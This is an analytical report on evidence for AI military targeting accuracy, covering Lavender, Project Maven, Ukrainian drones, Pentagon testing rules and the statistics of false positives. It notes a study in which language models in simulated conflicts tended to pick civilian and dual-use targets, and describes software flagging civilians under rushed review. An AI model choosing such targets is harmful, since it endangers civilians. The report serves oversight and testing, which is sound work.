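Iranian state media reported that several people had died and that some of the mines had exploded after people handled them. CBS News could not verify the images independently. If the reports are true and the mines had not yet reached their self-destruct time, a perfect timer would not have prevented the deaths. Altman and colleagues argued that mines around missile bases endanger few civilians because the bases lie inside large, closed perimeters. That argument applies only to mines that land inside the perimeters, and these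 were in a village.

The photographs showed no anti-personnel mines, although Gator bombs usually carry both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. An analyst quoted by Common Dreams said people might not have found the anti-personnel mines yet.

Human Rights Watch sent Hegseth thirteen questions on 3 April and requested answers within two weeks. It asked about the dates and places of any drops, the types of munition, and the precautions against mines that fail. If the Pentagon also disclosed how many mines it had dropped and their timer settings, clearance teams could attempt the count that missing records prevented in Kuwait.

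## Claims that AI selects targets accurately, and the evidence for them

It is easy to check whether a mine's timer worked, but "accurate" AI targeting can mean that software recognised a tank, that it correctly judged a man to be a fighter, or that a drone hit the target its pilot had picked. The best-known accuracy figure, about 90 percent for an Israeli system called Lavender, comes from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military denies using AI to identify fighters. Pentagon rules require realistic tests of autonomous weapons but set no maximum error rate. The office that oversees many of those tests lost about half its staff in 2025.

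### How data becomes a target

Software that looks for vehicles in drone video typically works in five steps:

1. A camera, radar or heat sensor records the scene.
2. A classifier searches the recording for patterns. Its makers have trained it on many images that people labelled "tank", "truck" and so on.
3. For each object, the classifier gives a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.87".
4. The software ignores every object that scores below a threshold somebody chose in advance.
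5. It follows the remaining objects from frame to frame, and either shows them to an operator or passes their position to a weapon.

The accuracy of target selection depends on the threshold as well as the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a tank a score of 0.87 and a tractor 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the software selects only the tank. If an officer lowers the threshold to 0.7 to catch tanks half hidden under trees, the software selects the tractor too. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the threshold used in the test. A score of 0.87 also doesn't mean that 87 percent of objects with that score are tanks, unless the makers have checked the scores against the true answers.

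A pressure fuze has a threshold too, but an engineer sets it in kilograms and can work out what is too light to set it off. A modern classifier's rule consists of millions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can't tell from those numbers how it will label a tractor that wasn't in its training data, so they have to test the classifier.

Software that judges people follows the same steps with different data. The table compares three tasks that the phrase "AI targeting" can cover.

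| Task | Usual data | What a high score should mean | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Video, radar, heat | This is a tank | Look at the object |
| Judging a person's status | Phone records, contacts, movements | This man belongs to an armed group | Compare with other intelligence |
| Recommending a target | Both of the above, with maps and orders | This target is worth striking now | Review the whole decision |

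A tank is recognisable by sight, at least in good light, but software has to infer a person's membership of an armed group from behaviour, and so does anyone who checks its answer. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how mistakes accumulate in this process. Software first turns raw camera, radar and phone data into something an analyst can use. Bad data, bias or invented details at that stage carry over into the analysis, so a mistranslated phone call can become a reason to suspect the caller.

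### Weapons and decision aids

Software that does any of the three tasks can be part of an autonomous weapon or a decision aid. A weapon is autonomous if it attacks without further human action once the software has produced its answer. If a person decides whether to attack, the software is a decision aid, however much that person relies on it.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a soldier sends it to destroy one tank he has picked on his screen. It is autonomous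 if he sends it to search a valley and destroy any tank of that model, even if it uses the same classifier in both cases.

As its users described it, Lavender is a decision aid that does not fire weapons, and an officer approves each strike. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to such software on its own.

Some analysts consider this line out of date. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring decision aids under weapons rules. The main argument for the proposal is that if officers approve nearly everything the software recommends, its errors affect strikes much as an autonomous weapon's would. The argument against it is that the rules would then cover much ordinary intelligence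 software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the present definitions, though he too sees confusion about what "autonomous weapons" means.

Much of that confusion concerns the phrase "human in the loop". A Pentagon official told the Washington news site NOTUS that a human is always in the loop and that the operator, not the software, is responsible (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). American policy does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the policy. The 2023 directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an operator might exercise hours before the weapon finds anything.

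### The promise of greater accuracy

The American delegation to the CCW made a detailed case for AI in weapons in a 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The paper's first example is from the mine debate, devices that make a weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. It then describes software that could help commanders notice civilians, predict the effects of a strike, and identify and engage military objectives more accurately. The paper bases its case on what the technology could do and gives no error rates for target selection.

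The Israeli military has made a similar claim about systems already in use, telling the Washington Post that they had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and its investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, raised questions about the systems' accuracy.

Software could plausibly do better than people at some of this work. Tired analysts miss things, and a program can compare a new image with thousands of old ones in seconds. But a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If software halves the share of mistaken targets and lets an army strike three times as many, the number of mistakes rises by half. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) recounts that Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz made this objection to the Israeli systems, writing that the systems' purpose was "target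 expansion, not refinement".

### Lavender in Gaza

The fullest account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The officers were anonymous, so readers cannot check their accounts against documents.

By this account, the military trained the machine on information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The machine learned which characteristics, or "features", these men shared, then searched the general population for them. Someone with several incriminating features received a high rating and "automatically" became a potential target, according to a passage quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

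In wartime, a system trained this way can mistake displaced civilians for militants. According to +972, a book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit described a very similar machine and gave frequent changes of phone or address as examples of useful features. Displaced families who have lost their homes and phones make the same changes as militants trying to avoid surveillance.

The 90 percent figure came from a manual check about two weeks into the war, according to the +972 text reposted by iSideWith. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people from the machine's results and judged that about nine in ten were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the machine's lists for wide use. The Israeli news site Ynet gave the same figure and method, but its report may draw on the same officers, so it adds little independent support.

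Random sampling was a sensible way to check the lists, and several hundred people are enough for a rough estimate. If the rate held for all 37,000 people on the lists, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. But the figure has three limitations that a larger sample would not have removed.

The checkers probably relied on much the same intelligence as Lavender. If the records linked a phone to a militant who had since given it away, both Lavender and the checkers could have identified the new owner as the militant. The officers told +972 that Lavender sometimes marked such people, along with relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name, and police and civil defence workers.

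Affiliation with Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and a clerk in a government ministry is normally a civilian. A checker who counted such a clerk as a correct identification would have raised the accuracy figure while approving an unlawful target.

The number of people marked depended on the threshold, which, according to +972, kept changing. A sample taken early in the war is weak evidence of the accuracy of lists that the machine produced later with a lower threshold.

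The officers' account of how they used the lists is more damaging than the error rate. One told +972 that he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, according to the copy held by the AI Incident Database. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. Checking for a male voice or name would catch the error if the machine had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a militant's brother. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites another intelligence source, who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". RUSI attributed such hurried checks to fatigue, pressure to approve more targets, and people's tendency to trust machines.

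The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

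If the military is right, 90 percent was only the accuracy of the machine's output before review, and the analysts would have corrected many of the mistakes. The relevant figure would then be the error rate after their review, which the statement does not include. If the officers are right, the review removed few errors, and the final error rate was close to the machine's. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute.

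Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a reason to distrust the tools' results, but it doesn't show how often they were wrong. Casualty figures don't show this either, because an army can identify a militant correctly and still kill his whole family. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that the military appeared to have accepted more civilian deaths per strike than before.

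### Project Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting programme. It began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone footage and grew into software that combines many kinds of sensor data. It is a decision aid that recommends targets to people.

Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers there could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's score was closer to 60 percent and could fall below 30 percent in snow. These figures concern the easiest of the three tasks and came from the software's users, who had less reason than its makers to overstate its accuracy.

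These claims also leave out how often the software mistakes other objects for targets, which a commander needs to know. "Identified a tank 60 percent of the time" gives only the share of tanks the software found. A system with that rate could mistake buses for tanks often or never.

An officer at Central Command told Manson that American forces used computer vision in February 2024 to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people verified what the software found. Manson does not say how many of the software's suggestions they rejected, which would be useful evidence. Vision software has improved a great deal since then, so figures from that time are a poor guide to how well Maven works now.

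### Drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who steers by live video, and jamming often cuts the link just before impact. With automatic final guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software then uses the camera image to track the target and fly the drone into it without a radio link.

The claims for this technology are about how often drones hit their targets. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. The official expected AI to raise the rate to about 80 percent. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) puts the rate at 10 to 20 percent without AI and 70 to 80 percent with it, and says an attack using AI might need one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

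The two sets of figures have different starting points, perhaps because units differ in skill and in how heavily the enemy jams them. Neither set includes a count of launches or a description of the trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain. It is easy to believe that the software helps, because it removes a known cause of failure.

However, a hit rate measures how well the software steers the drone to a target, and is almost no evidence of whether the target was chosen correctly. If a pilot mistakes a civilian van for a supply truck, the software will help destroy the van, and the attack will count as a success. The software can also make its own mistake by losing the marked vehicle behind a building and locking on to another. Under the American definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The 80 percent figure would be poor evidence of the accuracy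 of a drone that searches for targets itself, even one with the same camera and software.

### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool them. These requirements are more demanding than any in the 1996 mine protocol.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The officials must confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must confirm that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody will watch for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures.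 If its algorithms or intended targets change substantially, it needs a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive sets no permitted error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, and designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". One official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not specify them. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the equivalent duty concerns the department's ethical principles, which include reliability.

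In this respect the directive is nearly the reverse of Amended Protocol II, which set percentages but no procedure for checking them. A reasonable argument for leaving out a number is that a missile-defence gun at sea and a drone over a town need different limits. But without one, the officials who approve a weapon decide how well it must perform, and outsiders cannot tell what they decided.

The 2012 policy asked for measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 version asks for measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft the original policy and now works at the think tank CNAS, called this a softer requirement in a CNAS commentary (2023). The softer wording is also more accurate, since no finite test can ensure that a weapon never fails.

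Separate Department of Defense documents explain how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) provides procedures for trials under combat-like conditions. In September 2025 the department issued a guidebook for the earlier tests that engineers run during development. It recommends extensive simulation, deliberate attempts to fool the system, testing that continues as the software changes, and "runtime assurance", in which a separate safeguard monitors the AI while it operates. It also recommends writing an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. If the department published the case, critics could challenge particular steps in the argument.

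The US Defense Department has so far disclosed little about its reviews of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. Keeping a classifier's weaknesses secret makes sense, because an enemy could exploit them. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing how many weapons the reviewers had rejected.

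The directive may also change soon. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and review it every year. The deadline has passed and no replacement appears to be public, so the January 2023 version remains the latest outsiders can examine.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be tested for security and reliability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. It also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego worried that rapid deployment would take priority over testing. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked what would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if the update compressed testing. He was particularly worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon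 into attacking an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The directive gives a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Engineers test a weapon during development to check whether it meets its specifications. Operational tests show whether it is useful in combat, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The armed services run these tests, and DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and gives a second opinion on the results. For autonomous weapons, DOT&E also oversees test standards and decides what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use.

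In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre that supported the office, had been notified that all its work for DOT&E was over. The office therefore lost outside expertise as well as staff.

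Former officials interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse but might not reduce safety, since the services would still do the testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), sent to Congress on 30 June, provided evidence about the second opinions. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if this continued.

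Neither finding shows that an autonomous weapon passed a test it should have failed. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren, lawmakers singled out an Army assault aircraft that DOT&E had dropped from its oversight list. The risk for AI weapons is easier to see in the directive's requirements. Frequent software updates call for repeated tests and continued monitoring, and an office with half its former staff is now responsible for part of that work. A service that wants a weapon quickly also has less reason than DOT&E to look for the weapon's faults. GAO encountered the same problem with mines in 2002, when the department that defended their reliability also held the test records.

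### Anthropic and the Pentagon on reliability

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, publicly disputed the reliability of AI weapons. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said that without proper oversight the weapons could not match the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not object to them in principle.

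Amodei gave no error rate and described no test in his statement. A supplier that warns against a use of its own product gives up possible sales, which makes the warning more credible, though Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. His claim was about frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. The small vision programs that steer drones in Ukraine are a different technology, so their hit rates don't support or refute his claim.

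The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military" in posts quoted by Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). His accusation was about who should decide, and did not address the technical claim about reliability. The department could have replied that its own directive requires testing before any autonomous weapon enters service, so a supplier need not judge whether the weapon is reliable. But reliability would still matter under a "lawful purpose" standard, because the law forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective.

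The directive also assigns the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to Michael's position. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

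## What a test of AI target discrimination would have to show

An army that claims its software selects targets accurately needs to know how often the software flags civilians, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. If 1 person in 100 is a combatant, software that classifies 95 percent of people correctly can be wrong about five in six of those it flags. A low false positive rate also applies only to the conditions tested. Recent research found classifiers that scored above 95 percent in familiar scenes and below 25 percent in new ones. Ruling out a false positive rate above 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 conditions takes about 60,000 trials without an error, nearly as many trials as the United States ran on its self-destructing mines. A later software update can make the results out of date.

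### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Testers need three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags. Engineers also call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged people or objects that are real targets.

Precision depends on the software and on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everyone the software examines. Suppose it examines 1,000 people, 10 of them combatants, and flags 95 percent of the combatants and 5 percent of the 990 civilians. On average it flags 9.5 combatants and 49.5 civilians, or 59 people in all, so its precision is 9.5 / 59, about 16 percent.

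If the system had a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would flag about 10 civilians. Precision would rise to about 49 percent, so a person it flagged would still be slightly more likely to be a civilian than a combatant. Reaching 90 percent precision in this population would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000.

| Software | Combatants per 1,000 people | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
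| Flags 95% of combatants, 5% of civilians | 10 | 95% | 16% |
| Flags 95% of combatants, 5% of civilians | 500 | 95% | 95% |
| Flags 95% of combatants, 1% of civilians | 10 | 98.96% | 49% |
| Flags nobody | 10 | 99% | – |

The first two rows show the same software with the same accuracy but very different precision. The useless program in the last row has the highest accuracy because it classifies all 990 civilians correctly.

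People often overlook the base rate. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), which measured this mistake among machine learning students, recommends using counts of people instead of percentages. Erbacher (2022), of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that specialists in the field still had no clear idea how low a false alarm rate must be, despite a well-known warning published in 2000.

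A stricter threshold helps only up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match enough items on a list of suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches quickly reduces false positives, but it eventually makes the system miss many real targets too, so precision improves more slowly than a simple calculation suggests.

These measures are often mixed up in published figures for military systems. The 90 percent reported for Lavender was a precision figure, because the checkers sampled people the machine had already marked. It did not measure how many combatants the machine missed. Maven's 60 percent, as Bloomberg reported it, was the share of tanks that the software identified, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) calls Maven's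 60 percent its "accuracy" at identifying objects.

### Trials for every condition

Under the rule of three, a test needs about 3,000 trials without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the weapon's false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each trial has to present something the weapon should not attack, such as a bus or a farmer. Trials with tanks measure sensitivity, so they don't count towards the 3,000. If the weapon makes one error, the test needs about 4,700 trials in total.

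Wrongly flagging no more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles is not a demanding standard for a weapon that attacks whatever it flags. On a road used by 5,000 civilian vehicles a day, it would allow five wrongful attacks daily.

The 3,000 trials also cover only one set of conditions. Four kinds of terrain and five kinds of weather make 20 combinations, which need 60,000 trials. Testing each by day and by night doubles the number to 120,000.

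Spreading 3,000 trials evenly over all 20 conditions would put 150 in each, which would support a limit of only 2 percent on the false positive rate in any one condition. Suppose the software makes mistakes in only one of the 20 conditions, snow in a town, where it flags 1 bus in 50 as a target. Its average false positive rate over the 20 conditions is exactly 1 in 1,000, but people in snowy towns face twenty times that risk. The 150 trials in snowy towns would have about a 1 in 20 chance of missing the problem.

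Testers don't always need a full set of trials for every combination. They can treat light rain and drizzle as one condition, much as the Department of Defense grouped mine models with the same fuze design, but only if they present good evidence that both produce the same errors.

The trials must also be independent. A camera can record 3,000 frames of one bus in two minutes, but those frames are closer to one trial than to 3,000. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) similarly points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so a random split puts almost the same image in both the training and test sets.

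### Scores in unfamiliar conditions

Shaya tested how much a network relies on the vehicle itself when it identifies vehicles in radar images. The first test used MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. The network identified 99.1 percent correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network again. It still identified 73.3 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The network had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle, which was similar in the training and test images.

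A newer collection of radar images covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained the network on the two simplest, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8 percent on new images from those scenes, but 22.8 percent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blanking out the background raised the score to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of its errors. A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes.

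Accuracy also fell as the radar's angle moved further from those in the training data. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Adding more angles did not help when the total amount of training data was fixed.

Shaya found that when the network had training images of most vehicle types from the test angle but lacked them for a few, it recognised those few only 9 percent of the time at a 45-degree gap. It usually labelled them as one of the types it had seen from that angle. An army is likely to have better pictures of enemy tanks than of local farm machinery. If a weapon's classifier behaved the same way, it could label a tractor as a tank.

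Two other studies tested detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone's view of a city and trained six detectors on 1,000 images each. One detector was trained on images of clear weather, and each of the others on images of mostly one kind of bad weather. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) moved detectors that find drones in thermal images from one dataset to another.

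| Test | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar images, new scenes | Accuracy | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Simulated drone images, mixed bad weather | Precision | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Simulated drone images, mixed bad weather | Sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Heat images, different dataset | Combined detection score, 0 to 1 | 0.685 to 0.747 | Below 0.095 |

The weather figures are for the clear-weather detector on the hardest of three test sets. The five detectors trained in bad weather did better on that set, with precision between 0.40 and 0.46. Varied training therefore helps, but more than half of what those detectors flagged was still wrong.

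Three of the four heat-image datasets used shades of grey and the fourth used false colours, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers could not separate the effect of colour from that of differences in the scenes and camera positions. They also found that detectors could suddenly lose a drone when the camera adjusted its contrast.

These studies did not test weapons in service, and some of the training sets were tiny. Mistaking one civilian truck for another would make no difference if the weapon attacked neither. An army with millions of labelled combat images might get much better results, but it would need tests in new places to measure the improvement.

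*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes two other ways in which field data can differ from test data. In a label shift, the proportions of different kinds of object change, but each kind looks the same. If soldiers leave a town and refugees arrive, a larger share of the people the software identifies as soldiers will be civilians, even if its false positive rate is unchanged. In a concept shift, the same appearance means something different. A white van that delivered goods last month may now carry ammunition, and more testing on last month's images would not reveal the change.

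### When the right answer is in dispute

To check whether software correctly judged a man to be a combatant, testers have to know whether he was one, and their evidence may be wrong or open to different legal interpretations.

Errors in the reference records limit what a test can prove. Suppose testers choose 3,000 people whom intelligence files list as civilians, but the files are wrong about 1 in 100, so about 30 of them are combatants. If the software flags 30 people as combatants, the testers would have to investigate every case to find out whether the software or the files were wrong. If the software was trained on the same files, it may repeat their errors and get a perfect score.

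Staged exercises avoid part of the problem, because the organisers know who is playing which role. These exercises can test whether software recognises someone who is raising his hands, lying wounded or carrying a farm tool instead of a rifle, but not whether it recognises secret membership of an armed group, since an actor has no real history of calls and contacts. For such judgements, testers could ask several analysts and lawyers to label each case separately and publish how often they disagreed. If the experts disagree about 5 percent of cases, their labels give little support to a claimed error rate of 0.1 percent.

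### Opponents, updates and shared errors

An enemy can change what a camera records much more easily than he can slow the clock in a mine. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, studied the most obvious method, camouflage. The team, based mainly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had 360 training photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. The detectors it tested performed substantially worse on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

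The researchers then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. This raised detection scores, on a 100-point scale, by 20.1 points for foliage, 14.4 for netting, and 4.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, which was harder to imitate. Engineers can therefore prepare a detector for a disguise they know about, even with little real data.

Camouflage mostly makes a weapon miss real targets. Civilians face more danger if an enemy makes protected objects look like targets, or if enemy fighters start driving the same vans as everyone else. The rule of three does not apply here, because it assumes that the cases in the field resemble those in the test, and an enemy looks for cases the testers left out. Red teams, groups that try to fool the system before an enemy does, can find some of these weaknesses, but failing to find one does not produce a confidence bound.

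Software also changes after the test. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Completing 60,000 trials in that time would take 2,000 a day. Results for an older model may be a poor guide to its replacement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested off-the-shelf language models in simulated conflicts. The models tended to choose civilian and dual-use targets, and the choice of model affected the legal and moral risk more than any other factor the study examined. Newer models may behave differently, which is a good reason to repeat the test.

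An AI agent that keeps a memory can change slightly within a week, even without an update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices for use on AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools. They concluded that testers could still support narrow claims, such as how an agent behaves within a defined mission, but not broad claims about the whole system. They also recommended setting conditions under which test evidence expires. Their findings apply less to a simple image classifier, whose program stays fixed until someone replaces it.

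The last difficulty is that every copy of a program has the same faults. A bad component may spoil one production lot of mines, but if a classifier mistakes a common model of minibus for a missile launcher, every weapon running it can make that mistake on the same day.

Shared errors also weaken second opinions. Suppose two analysts each wrongly flag 1 civilian in 100, for unrelated reasons. Both would flag the same civilian only about once in 10,000 cases. If two drones run the same software and view the scene in much the same way, they may both flag the same civilian nearly once in 100 cases, so their agreement would add almost no evidence. But engineers who discover a fault can correct every connected weapon at once, which nobody could do for mines already on the ground.

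### Where software is easier to test than a mine

A mine that explodes destroys its timer and battery, so nobody can examine them afterward. Targeting software can record the image it received, the score it gave, the threshold in force and the version it was running. People had to guess which mines in Kuwait had armed because the mines sent back no such record.

Records are useful only if someone keeps them and checks them against what was there. Kane and Chaudhry report that American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, and that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct. A small drone may destroy its records along with its target unless it transmits them first.

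Engineers can replay recorded cases through each new version of the software to check whether an update has brought back an old error. This is quick, since running 60,000 stored images takes far less time than laying 60,000 mines. But a replay can't show how the software would perform in a town where nobody has recorded anything. The stored cases may also come mostly from places where the old software pointed the sensors.

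Sorting the errors takes longer than producing them, because people have to look for patterns by hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI model meant to speed this up by grouping a classifier's errors and describing each group. The model found faults that the researchers had deliberately added to non-military images. With military images, it grouped errors by surroundings, but its descriptions of different groups overlapped, so a person would still have to work out what had gone wrong.

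Simulation lets testers change one condition at a time, create situations too dangerous to stage, and gradually hide more of a vehicle. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, added black bars, rain and snow to images of 18 types of military vehicle and measured performance as the hidden share grew. A commander could use the resulting curve to see when to stop trusting the software. Simulated results still need checking against real ones, as Stein and colleagues did by testing on photographs of real camouflage.

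Ngu and colleagues also tried a safeguard that rejects detections that break learned rules, for example when a pedestrian overlaps a vehicle. On the hardest test set, it raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54 and barely changed its sensitivity. That is a large gain for a simple check, but almost half of the remaining detections were false.

Showing that software makes fewer errors than people can take far fewer trials than showing that its error rate is below a fixed limit. If analysts wrongly flag 5 percent of civilians and the software flags 1 percent, about 300 civilian cases judged by both will usually be enough to show that the software does better. The 18th Airborne Corps compared soldiers with Maven in this way, and the soldiers did better at the time. Such a test needs to give the people and the software the same images and a realistic amount of time.

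When people and software work together, testers have to measure their combined performance. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues for evaluating the model together with its data, operators, command structure and pace of work. The final error rate depends on the reviewers as well as the software. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians and reviewers catch nine in ten of those errors, 1 in 1,000 civilians is still wrongly flagged. If hurried reviewers catch only one in ten, the rate is 9 in 1,000. Testers could plant known errors among the software's recommendations and count how many the reviewers reject when working at wartime speed.

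The Patriot air-defence system shows the danger of testing the machine alone. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three crew members, although the system was mature and had a narrow task. A later official inquiry, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, found that operators had no way to question the system's information when its assumptions failed.

Speed is a poor substitute for these measurements. The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this figure and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy.

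### Checking a claim without revealing secrets

An army does not have to publish its software or its test images for someone else to check its claim.

| Method | What can stay secret | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test body | Software, test cases and detailed results | Whether the system passed, and its overall error rates |
| Sealed test set | Test cases, and the software from everyone but the tester | How different systems score on the same cases |
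| Incident reporting | Technical details of the system | What kinds of error occur in use |

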